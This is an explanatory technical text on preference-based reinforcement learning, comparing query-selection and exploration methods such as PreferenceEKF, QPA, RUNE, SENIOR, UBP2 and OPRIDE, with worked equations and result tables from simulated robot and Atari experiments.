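With only a few weights, the program can represent its uncertainty well and learn from tens of answers. But someone has to choose the features. If passengers dislike jerky steering and no feature measures it, the model can't learn to avoid it, however many answers it gets.

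Gaussian processes relax the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features. They treat the rewards of any group of clips as jointly normally distributed, with higher correlations between clips that have similar features. If two clips have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variances, raising the estimate for one by 1 raises the estimate for the other by 0.8. An answer can therefore change the predictions for similar clips without anyone having to specify a formula for how reward depends on the features. Biyik and colleagues note that these models take a lot of computation to fit, which is another reason to collect answers in batches. The models also need a useful measure of similarity, which is hard to define for images.

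A neural network can learn its own features, but tracking uncertainty about all its weights takes a lot of memory and computation. A small reward model with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights. A normal distribution over these weights needs a covariance matrix, which records how the uncertainty about each weight relates to the uncertainty about every other. The matrix would have about 29 million entries, and that number grows with the square of the number of weights.

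### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid most of this cost by tracking uncertainty in only a few directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on evidence that the useful solutions for a large network lie in a much smaller space. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, the method writes

$$\theta = A z + \theta_*,$$

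where $\theta_*$ is a starting set of weights, $z$ is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix $A$ translates changes in $z$ into changes in the whole network. The covariance matrix for $z$ has only 40,000 entries.

The program first trains the network on eight answered pairs and saves its weights at 200 points along the way. The directions in which the weights moved most become the columns of $A$, and the final weights become $\theta_*$. If no answered pairs exist, random directions also work. For each new query, the program then:

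1. draws 100 samples of $z$ and turns each into a complete reward model;
2. uses the samples to calculate the mutual information of pairs in a fixed pool;
3. asks the teacher about the pair with the highest score;
4. updates the mean and covariance of $z$ from that answer alone.

The last step uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the unknown quantity is $z$ and each answer is a measurement. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of $z$, $\hat p$ the predicted chance that clip 1 wins, and $y$ the answer, which is 1 if it does. The update is

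$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-\hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K S K^\top,$$

$$S = G\Sigma G^\top + V, \qquad K = \Sigma G^\top S^{-1}.$$

$V$ represents noise in the answers. $G$ measures how strongly the prediction depends on $z$ and equals $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ times the slope of $R_1 - R_2$.

Suppose $z$ is a single number with variance 0.07, $V$ is also 0.07 and the slope is 4. If the model predicts a tie, $G$ is 1 and $K$ is 0.5, so an answer moves the estimate by 0.25 and halves the variance. If the model predicts that clip 1 will win with probability 0.98, the expected answer moves the estimate by only 0.002 and the variance hardly changes. Even the opposite answer moves it by only 0.08. The estimate therefore changes little when the teacher contradicts a confident prediction, which limits the damage from a wrong key press but also slows the correction of a confident mistake.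 Zhou and Biyik refine each update five times, so their program would give somewhat different figures.

The researchers compared the method with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks, with 12 runs each. The first was an ensemble of five networks. The second, dropout, switches off random parts of a single network to obtain varied predictions. The third, the Laplace method, places a normal distribution around the trained weights, and the fourth samples only the weights of the network's final layer. Every model received 60 answers from a scripted teacher that made some mistakes, plus the eight initial ones. They measured how well each model predicted answers to new pairs and averaged this accuracy over the course of learning. The table shows differences in that average on a normalised scale.

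| Method | Gain from choosing queries instead of drawing them at random | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose queries |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | none |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Sampling the final layer | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

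PreferenceEKF predicted answers better than the ensemble, mainly because of how it learns from each answer rather than how it chooses queries. It did almost as well with random queries, and was still about 0.04 ahead of where the ensemble was with chosen queries. Choosing queries helped the ensemble much more, perhaps because the ensemble had more room to improve.

The number of samples does not explain the lead either, because PreferenceEKF remained ahead when Zhou and Biyik limited every method to five models. It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble, although the ensemble retrained on all earlier answers each time, while PreferenceEKF used only the newest. When the researchers cut the other methods' training to match PreferenceEKF's computing budget, the ensemble failed to learn the preferences. In three runs of one task, PreferenceEKF's predicted probabilities matched the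 actual frequencies most closely, but the ensemble did slightly better on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of each prediction.

Mutual information was the only score that did at least roughly as well as random selection with all five methods. With disagreement or entropy, PreferenceEKF did no better than with random queries. This supports using mutual information by default when a program can draw enough samples, but the small gains for PreferenceEKF show that a better score may add little to a model that already learns well from random pairs.

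Better predictions did not lead to better policies when Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on recorded behaviour. The policies from all five methods performed about equally well, and matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward. The experiments used fixed collections of clips, so they did not test the method on new behaviour from a changing policy. When a crowd of people answered the queries instead of the scripted teacher, no method predicted preferences well and none gained from choosing its queries. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among these people, which a single normal distribution cannot represent.

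## Why scored queries often do little better than random ones

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with choosing pairs at random. On some tasks, the random pairs produced the better agent. The results were averaged over five runs for each simulated robot, with 700 answers from a scripted teacher, and three runs for each Atari game, with 5,500 answers. Ibarz and colleagues later tried disagreement sampling on Atari. It did no better than random selection and slowed updates to the reward model, so they chose all their clips at random.

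Scored queries show their clearest gains over random ones on one robot, the four-legged Quadruped. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement or entropy beat random selection on Quadruped, averaged over ten runs, but neither score helped on Walker or Cheetah, which are easier. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested Quadruped again, with ten runs and budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 answers, and both scores again beat random selection. Coverage, which spreads the queries over different behaviour, did no better than random selection.

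Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained simulated robots for several teachers with conflicting wishes, such as speed and low effort. On a version of Cheetah, with five runs, entropy sampling from a pool ten times the size of the batch was consistently but only slightly ahead of random selection. Clip length mattered more. With 300 answers per teacher, the agent learned faster at first from single steps and 35-step clips, but it stopped improving after about 200,000 steps and was overtaken by the agent trained on 50-step clips.

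Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which clips the program picks. However, they counted answers, not viewing time, and a pair of 50-step clips shows fifty times as much behaviour as a pair of single steps. A team that already uses clips of one or two seconds probably has most of the gain from longer clips.

### Noise, ties and overlapping questions

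An ensemble of three networks gives a very noisy measure of uncertainty. Suppose the reward model is equally uncertain about every candidate pair, and the three predictions for each pair follow the same normal distribution. By chance, the measured variance in the top-scoring tenth of pairs would average 3.3 times its true value, although the model would learn just as much from answers about the other pairs. Real pairs do differ in uncertainty, so the scores carry some information, but much of the ranking is due to chance.

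Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, choosing queries by score improved their ensemble's predictions but not the resulting policies.

Scores also favour pairs that are hard to compare. B-Pref measured this with a scripted teacher that declared a tie whenever two clips' rewards differed by less than a tenth of the average reward for a clip of that length. If the policy earned 500 over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip would earn 25 on average, so any difference below 2.5 would count as a tie. On Quadruped, with 2,000 queries, the disagreement and entropy methods led to more ties than the other methods but still produced the best agents.

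Ties therefore do not explain the weak results with scripted teachers, but they may matter more with people. A scripted teacher detects every tie, while a person may guess, and Mu and colleagues found that people make more mistakes when clips have similar rewards.

Overlap between queries is another possible cause. With a budget of 2,000, the B-Pref program chose 200 queries at a time, so many probably overlapped. Yet scoring by disagreement or entropy worked better alone than in the hybrid methods, which also spread the queries out. Overlap may do little harm with a neural reward model, or B-Pref's distance measure may be too crude to detect it.

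### Queries about behaviour the policy has abandoned

Clips drawn from the replay buffer often show behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Scoring queries by how much reward models disagree can make this worse, because the models tend to disagree most about unusual behaviour. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this mismatch is why scored queries so often do little better than random ones. The answers may improve the reward model's average accuracy over the whole buffer but do little for its accuracy where the policy is learning.

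They demonstrated the problem with an agent that moves across a square field from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10). It can move by up to 1 along each axis per step, so the shortest route takes nine steps. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. They trained PEBBLE on this task with only eight queries, one per session, each comparing two clips of five steps.

After a random first query, both random selection and disagreement sampling mostly picked clips from places the current policy did not visit. The agent learned much faster when the program picked clips that the policy had just produced. The learned reward penalised detours more strictly than the true one, which gave the agent clearer guidance towards a straight path.

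Hu and colleagues then checked for the same problem on Walker and Cheetah. They calculated that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE selected for queries. Drawing the clips from recent experience, with the rest of PEBBLE unchanged, raised that likelihood substantially, and the agents performed much better.

### How QPA works

Hu and colleagues built a method called query-policy alignment (QPA) on this idea. It requires changing about 20 lines of the B-Pref code.

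1. The program keeps the ten most recent episodes in a separate small buffer. Each new episode replaces the oldest.
2. In each session, the program draws random pairs of clips from this buffer and the teacher compares them. QPA uses a single reward model and no score.
3. The program crops clips as SURF does, but makes 20 shorter pairs from each answered pair, while SURF's published code makes only one. The original clips have 50 steps and the cropped ones 35 to 45.
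4. The program fits the reward model to the cropped pairs and relabels the whole replay buffer.
5. The program trains the critic and the policy on batches of past steps. Half of each batch comes from the ten recent episodes and half from the whole replay buffer. After the last answer, the program goes back to drawing every step from the whole buffer.

Training on recent steps greatly changes the data the critic learns from. An episode of Walker lasts 1,000 steps, so the small buffer holds 10,000. If the replay buffer holds 500,000 steps, an ordinary batch of 1,024 contains about 20 recent ones, while QPA's contains about 522. On Walker, the teacher answers queries every 20,000 steps, so the clips always show behaviour from after the previous session.

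Hu and colleagues support the design with a bound on the critic's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward on the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let $\alpha$ be the average error of the critic in estimating the return under that learned reward. Then the critic's average error in estimating the true return is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

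where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the return. Recent queries reduce $\varepsilon$ and recent training steps reduce $\alpha$.

The bound covers only how accurately the critic evaluates the current policy. Improving the policy also requires comparing its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and the reward model may be very inaccurate for those rare actions.

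### How much QPA gained

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs per method and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. PEBBLE and SURF used disagreement sampling with three reward models. Every method received the same number of answers on the same schedule. The table gives final returns for locomotion and success rates in per cent for the arm, with standard deviations.

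| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 ± 22 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
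| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods on every task, and also at six other budgets on the locomotion tasks. If QPA and PEBBLE were equally good, QPA would lead on all nine tasks by chance only about once in 500 times. The differences on individual tasks are much less certain. If the standard deviations reflect differences between runs, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is more than twice its standard error only on the two Walker tasks, and is about a quarter of its standard error on the arm tasks.

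Results at the other budgets suggest roughly how many answers QPA can save. On Walker walking, it earned 672 with 60 answers, while PEBBLE earned 571 with 150. On Quadruped running, QPA with 600 answers did about as well as PEBBLE with 1,000. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah when two of the researchers gave the 100 answers themselves.

Query selection accounts for only part of QPA's lead. Hu and colleagues added QPA's three changes to PEBBLE in turn. Recent queries helped on their own, but the full gain also required training on recent steps. Training on recent steps without recent queries brought slight gains on some tasks. Cropping helped on most tasks.

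PEBBLE, the baseline, also drew its queries from the latest 100 episodes, so it was less out of date than the argument implies. On Walker, 100 episodes is about 100,000 steps, or five feedback sessions. QPA dropped disagreement sampling when it narrowed the source of clips to ten episodes, so the results do not show whether disagreement sampling among recent clips would work even better.

Performance on the locomotion tasks fell when the program drew 20 or 50 per cent of its queries from the whole replay buffer, which includes older clips. Hu and colleagues had considered that older clips might show better behaviour worth asking about, but random draws find such clips only by chance.

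A buffer can also be too small. A buffer of five episodes did not consistently work better than one of ten, probably because its clips were too similar. On Quadruped running, fifty episodes gave no improvement. The arm tasks used 30 or 60 episodes, so ten is not right for every task.

### Keeping the answers up to date

The reward model also needs new answers as the policy changes. In the 2017 test where all queries came early in training, the scripted teacher still gave the full 700 or 5,500 answers, so the endless rallies in Pong came from the timing of the answers, not their number.

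Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best of their runs with 6,800 answers, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while answers were still coming in, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. It found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly, so its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. In ordinary training, the teacher sees such behaviour in the clips once the agent uses it often, and can rate it lower. Performance still dropped temporarily in some cases, especially when the teacher's answers contained mistakes, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

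QPA also depends on new answers. On the Quadruped tasks, it at first learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving after the teacher's last answer. With a larger budget and a teacher who answered throughout training, QPA scored higher than SAC on Quadruped running.

### Results that old clips cannot explain

Disagreement sampling also failed in experiments where the clips were recent. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods avoid the problem of old clips, because their clips come from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, but disagreement sampling still made some of their agents worse. Ibarz and colleagues drew each round's clips from the latest 100,000 steps and found no gain from disagreement sampling. In both cases, noisy scores are a more likely explanation than old clips.

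LEMUR's results are harder to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' argument. Its agents explore for 100,000 steps before they start to learn the Cheetah task, and every query in the rest of training uses clips from that exploration, so none shows the current policy. Even so, the agents' returns stayed within 10 per cent of those of agents trained on the true rewards.

Speed and effort may be simple enough for a reward model to learn from exploratory clips and apply to good running. Adikari and colleagues also used far more answers than QPA: 3,900 per teacher by default, against 100 on Cheetah. They did not test recent clips, which might have worked even better. But their result suggests that variety can partly make up for the clips being old, since exploration covers much more behaviour than the untrained policies of 2017 did.

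### When recent queries leave the agent stuck

Suppose a robot has learned to shuffle along on its knees, which the teacher would rate at 0.5 per step. It stood up briefly during exploration, which the teacher would rate at 0.8, but the reward model predicts only 0.2 because none of the teacher's answers has covered standing. The policy has no incentive to stand, so standing never appears in the recent clips and the teacher cannot correct the estimate.

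If the reward model had instead predicted 0.9 for standing, the policy would have tried it, and the new clips would have let the teacher correct the error. So recent queries are much better at correcting rewards that are too high than ones that are too low.

The agent can escape only if something else leads it to try the neglected behaviour. QPA uses SAC, which encourages randomness in the policy's actions, and QPA performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed that encouragement. Small random changes may gradually turn a walk into a run, but they are unlikely to produce the long sequence of movements needed to stand up.

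Older queries lowered performance in tests on locomotion tasks that reward each small gain in speed or posture. The result may not hold for tasks in which the agent has to give up one behavior before it can learn a better one.

Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *SENIOR* (2025) adds exploration that favours states that people prefer and that the agent has rarely visited, so that the program has more relevant clips to choose from.

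*STAIR* (2025) deals with tasks that have several stages, where even recent clips can make a poor pair. For example, one clip might show a gripper reaching for a drawer and the other the gripper pulling it open. In an experiment, participants clearly preferred clips that started later in the task. The robot learns little about how to reach for the drawer from an answer that reflects this preference. In tasks where some stages matter more to people than others, comparing clips from the same stage made learning more efficient than conventional query selection.

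In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed store of experience and never produces new clips. For this setting, *OPRIDE* (2026) selects pairs by how much estimates of future return disagree, instead of how much estimates of reward disagree. The aim is to learn which policy is best without asking about parts of the reward function that would not affect the answer.

### A procedure for choosing pairs

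Random pairs of recent clips are a sensible baseline. They need only one reward model, and as part of QPA they did better on average than disagreement sampling over older experience.

1. Draw random pairs from the ten latest episodes and look through about 20 of them. If most pairs look nearly identical, widen the source to 30 or 60 episodes.
2. If the task has distinct stages, pair clips from the same stage.
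3. With an off-policy algorithm, take half of each training batch from the same recent episodes until the teacher has given the last answer.
4. Spread the answers over the whole of training and keep some for the end. If the predicted reward keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse, ask about the new behaviour immediately.
5. If progress stalls, have a person pick a few promising older clips and compare them with recent ones. If the older clips win and the reward model predicted otherwise, the policy may be neglecting something better. None of the experiments above tested this precaution, but it avoids relying on random draws to find good clips.
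6. Try a score only once this baseline works. Use disagreement or mutual information to choose among recent pairs only. Use a scripted teacher on a similar simulated task for the comparison, so that it costs no human answers, and judge the score by the trained agent's return.

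## Exploring to find behaviour worth asking about

A robot that shuffles along on its knees instead of standing up can get unstuck by trying unfamiliar behaviour. This exploration uses up steps in the environment, but the new behaviour then appears in clips. The program can also explore by choosing queries about behaviour that the current policy does not produce, though these queries use up the teacher's answers. The two kinds of exploration depend on each other, because the teacher can't judge standing until a clip shows it, and the reward model learns nothing from that clip until the teacher compares it with another.

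### Rewarding novelty

To make an agent explore, researchers usually add an intrinsic reward, or bonus, to the learned reward. The policy then trains on

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, r^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the weight of the bonus at step $t$. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried three general measures of novelty as the bonus:

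- State entropy works like the novelty reward that PEBBLE uses before the first query, but it continues during training. To save time, the program looks for nearest neighbours in a random sample of 512 stored states.
- Prediction error comes from a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The bonus is the size of its error, which tends to be large in unfamiliar situations.
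- Disagreement comes from five dynamics models that make the same prediction. The bonus is the variance of their answers.

All three helped PEBBLE learn faster on simulated robot-arm tasks.

Prediction error and disagreement behave differently when the environment is random. Suppose a push sends a block to position 0 or position 1 with equal probability. A well-trained model predicts 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the prediction-error bonus never fades and the robot may keep pushing the block forever. Five well-trained models all predict about 0.5, so their disagreement falls to almost zero.

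As with PEBBLE's early exploration, none of these bonuses depends on what the teacher wants.

### RUNE

Liang and colleagues designed RUNE to make exploration depend on the teacher's answers. It uses the ensemble of reward models that PEBBLE already trains. The learned reward is the average of the three models' predictions, and the bonus is their standard deviation:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\sigma_r(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

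The bonus leads the agent to states where the reward models disagree, and those visits produce clips for later queries. After each refit, the program recomputes the average and standard deviation of the models' predictions for the whole replay buffer. RUNE computes its bonus from the reward models it already trains, so it needs no extra networks, whereas bonuses based on dynamics models do.

The weight $\beta_0$ is 0.05, which makes the bonus very small. Suppose that the three models give these predictions for two states:

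| Predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.082 | 0.304 |
| −0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.694 | 0.101 |

Although the models have almost no information about the second state and one of them rates it far above the first, the agent still prefers the first by a wide margin. Making the two equal would require a $\beta$ of about 0.38, more than seven times its starting value.

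RUNE limits every prediction to between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three predictions cannot exceed 0.94. The bonus is therefore at most 0.047 per step, and it can reverse the order of two states only if their average predictions differ by less than that. The bonus probably matters most early in training, when the reward model has been trained on few answers and gives many states similar average predictions.

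The bonus also shrinks during training. Liang and colleagues tried decay rates $\rho$ of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve $\beta$ about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps.

### How much RUNE gained

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks and to Preference PPO on a seventh task, which was pressing a button. A scripted teacher answered the queries without mistakes. The table gives final success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs. The last column gives each gain divided by the standard error of the difference.

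| Task | Answers | Without RUNE | With RUNE | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10,000 | 98 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 | 0.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 94 ± 8 | 99 ± 2 | 1.4 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 | 1.1 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80 ± 8 | 90 ± 14 | 1.4 |
| Unlocking a door | 5,000 | 66 ± 42 | 80 ± 40 | 0.5 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 64 ± 45 | 80 ± 40 | 0.6 |
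| Opening a door | 4,000 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | none |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 90 ± 20 | 100 ± 0 | 1.1 |
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | none |
| Closing a door | 500 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 | 1.1 |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 94 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 | 1.7 |
| Closing a window | 500 | 86 ± 28 | 99 ± 2 | 1.0 |
| Pressing a button | 20,000 | 46 ± 20 | 64 ± 18 | 1.5 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 35 ± 31 | 51 ± 27 | 0.9 |

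No individual gain is as large as twice its standard error. If four of five runs always succeed and one always fails, the result is 80 ± 40, so an improvement from there to 100 ± 0 may be due to one run.

The results are more convincing when taken together. RUNE had the higher average in twelve rows and tied at 100 per cent in the other two. On all seven tasks, its average with half the answers was at least as high as the original method's with the full budget.

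Part of this advantage may come from tuning. Liang and colleagues report the best results from the three decay rates, while PEBBLE kept its original settings. Suppose that all three rates work equally well and that success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If the researchers chose the rate from the same runs that they reported, picking the best of three five-run averages would add about 15 points by chance, which is about as large as RUNE's whole gain on unlocking a door.

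Their other experiments give some support to the idea itself. RUNE learned faster than all three general novelty bonuses, whose decay rates were chosen from the same options. In the window-closing task, cutting each session from 50 queries to 10 greatly reduced PEBBLE's success but not RUNE's. In the door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the true one as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences between reward functions that cannot change the best policy.

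*SENIOR* later found a smaller and less consistent benefit. RUNE averaged 60 per cent success on six robot-arm tasks, against 53 per cent for PEBBLE. It was much worse at locking a door, with 54 per cent against 82, and slightly worse at unlocking one. The two methods used different scores to pick queries, so RUNE's exploration bonus may not account for every difference.

### Exploring near what people prefer

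RUNE can send an agent to places that are uncertain but irrelevant to the task. The SENIOR paper mapped where a robot's hand went while it learned to lock a door. With RUNE, the hand's visits showed no obvious concentration around the lock, whereas with SENIOR they were concentrated there within 200,000 steps.

SENIOR's bonus compares two densities. The program estimates how often each hand position $p$ appears in the preference data, $f_P(p)$, and how often it appears in the agent's general experience, $f_E(p)$. It then computes

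$$g(p) = \frac{f_P(p)}{f_E(p)}$$

and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that three positions have these densities:

| Position | $f_P$ | $f_E$ | $g$ | Bonus before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lock, seldom visited | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Near the lock, often visited | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Empty corner, seldom visited | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The rarely visited position near the lock gets the largest bonus. The bonus has a starting weight of 0.1, so its largest value is about twice RUNE's. But a position that appears in no answered clip has a density close to zero in the preference data, so it gets almost no bonus, however new it is. SENIOR is therefore better at returning an agent to promising places than at discovering behaviour that no teacher has seen.

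The method also changes which pairs of clips the teacher compares. It draws random pairs from the replay buffer and keeps the 30 per cent in which the hand moves around most. From these, it picks the pairs whose main lines of movement differ most. A pair in which the arm reaches left in one clip and up in the other is easier to judge than a pair in which it barely moves. The method finds each line with principal component analysis, which does not show which way the hand travelled along it, so it cannot reliably distinguish left from right.

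The researchers tested SENIOR as an addition to PEBBLE and to Meta-Reward-Net, using a scripted teacher and five runs. The table gives success rates in per cent after a million steps.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | RUNE | QPA | SENIOR with PEBBLE | SENIOR with Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking a door | 250 | 82 | 54 | 90 | 92 | 98 |
| Closing a window | 250 | 60 | 80 | 26 | 98 | 100 |
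| Pressing a handle | 250 | 42 | 58 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| Opening a window | 250 | 20 | 60 | 36 | 68 | 90 |
| Opening a door | 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Unlocking a door | 1,000 | 52 | 48 | 28 | 84 | 96 |
| Average | | 53 | 60 | 53 | 86 | 97 |

Meta-Reward-Net averaged 54 per cent on its own and 70 per cent with RUNE. These gains are much larger than those in RUNE's own experiments. Removing either the bonus or the selection rule from the version with Meta-Reward-Net lowered performance, but what remained still beat Meta-Reward-Net alone. The selection rule mattered more for locking a door, while the exploration bonus mattered more for pressing a handle. Performance with the selection rule fell sharply when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong.

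The four tests on a real robot arm measured how well policies trained in simulation worked on the physical robot. The researchers adapted the simulator to match the real set-up, then ran the trained policies on the arm without further learning. For each method, they took the best policy from all its runs and tried it 20 times per task. SENIOR succeeded 85 per cent of the time at opening a door, 100 per cent at closing one, 90 per cent at opening a box and 60 per cent at closing it. The best competing results were 55, 100, 55 and 35 per cent. SENIOR's policies transferred well to the arm, but all the exploration took place in simulation, and testing one selected policy per method gives little evidence of how reliably the method trains.

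### Planning towards uncertainty

RUNE gives its bonus after the agent has reached an uncertain state. With *UBP2*, the agent instead uses a learned dynamics model to look for such states in advance. At each step, it plans much as MoP-RL does, scoring 512 imagined action sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long, and refining the 64 best over six rounds. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the new state.

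For a plan of $H$ steps, the score is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\bar r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\bar q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the predicted reward and $\bar q$ is the predicted return after the plan ends. The terms $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ measure uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and that return. The program adjusts their weights during training. Once the teacher has given the last answer, the program stops planning and uses an ordinary learned policy. The agent therefore seeks out uncertain places only while the teacher can still answer questions about them.

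The tests covered ten arm tasks with budgets of 500 to 10,000 answers and 10 to 15 runs per task. The researchers measured success averaged over a million steps of training, which favours methods that learn early. They also tested versions with parts of the method removed, running each version five times.

| Method | Average success, per cent |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1 |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
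| Without uncertainty about later return | 74.3 |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8 |
| Without its rule for choosing queries | 69.3 |
| Without any of these | 62.6 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 61.6 |
| RUNE | 60.8 |

Most of the gain over RUNE came from seeking uncertainty, since planning alone did little better than RUNE. But uncertainty about the reward, which RUNE uses, added almost nothing once the other terms were present. An agent that can't yet predict what happens when it pushes a drawer may benefit more from learning to predict this than from visiting states where its reward models differ.

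The rule for choosing queries is harder to explain. Its published algorithm scores a pair by adding the average predicted chance that clip 1 wins to the standard deviation of the predictions. A pair with predictions of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 scores 0.99, while one with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 scores only 0.83. The rule therefore ranks the pair whose answer the models can already predict above the pair on which their predictions differ. Swapping the two clips also changes the score. The rule still helped in the experiments, but the formula gives little reason to expect it to help elsewhere.

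Results from camera images were mixed. On Walker, UBP2 did about as well as planning without the uncertainty terms, and both beat the methods that do not plan. On Cheetah, the methods that do not plan did better.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses randomised exploration as an alternative to seeking uncertainty. The randomised approach is easier to compute and comes with theoretical guarantees.

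### Exploring a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can explore only through the preference queries it makes. *OPRIDE* chooses these queries by looking for disagreement between predictions of future return instead of reward.

OPRIDE trains two reward models and a value function for each, which estimates future return under that model. For clips A and B, its score is

$$\left|\left(V_1(A)-V_2(A)\right)-\left(V_1(B)-V_2(B)\right)\right|.$$

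Suppose that $V_1$ rates clip A at 8 and clip B at 4, while $V_2$ rates them at 5 and 6. The score is |(8 − 5) − (4 − 6)|, or 5, because $V_1$ rates A higher by 4 while $V_2$ rates B higher by 1. If the ratings of B were 7 and 4 instead, the score would be 0. The two functions would still differ on how good each clip is, but both would rate A higher by 1, so the answer would not help to choose between the functions.

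The method also guards against rewards that are too high. For the 30 per cent of steps on which its value estimates vary most, it cuts the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. A reward ten steps later then counts for about 3 per cent of its value instead of 90 per cent, so distant rewards have less influence where the estimates are uncertain.

With ten answers per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on a normalised scale over ten arm tasks and five runs. The next best method averaged 57.0. The researchers also kept the change in discount factor and varied only the choice of queries:

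| Task | Random queries | Reward disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching a point | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

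Choosing queries by reward disagreement again did no better than choosing them at random. OPRIDE's rule beat both on every task, although about two thirds of its average gain over random queries came from the peg-insertion and sweeping tasks.

Ten answers were enough partly because the data already contained useful behaviour. Each dataset held 1,000 attempts. A program that could do the task produced 50 of them, with some noise added, and a version of it that often acted at random produced the other 950. An agent learning from scratch would first have to discover useful behaviour. More answers still helped on some tasks. On hammering, the score rose from 50.3 with ten answers to 75.9 with 20, then levelled off at about 80.

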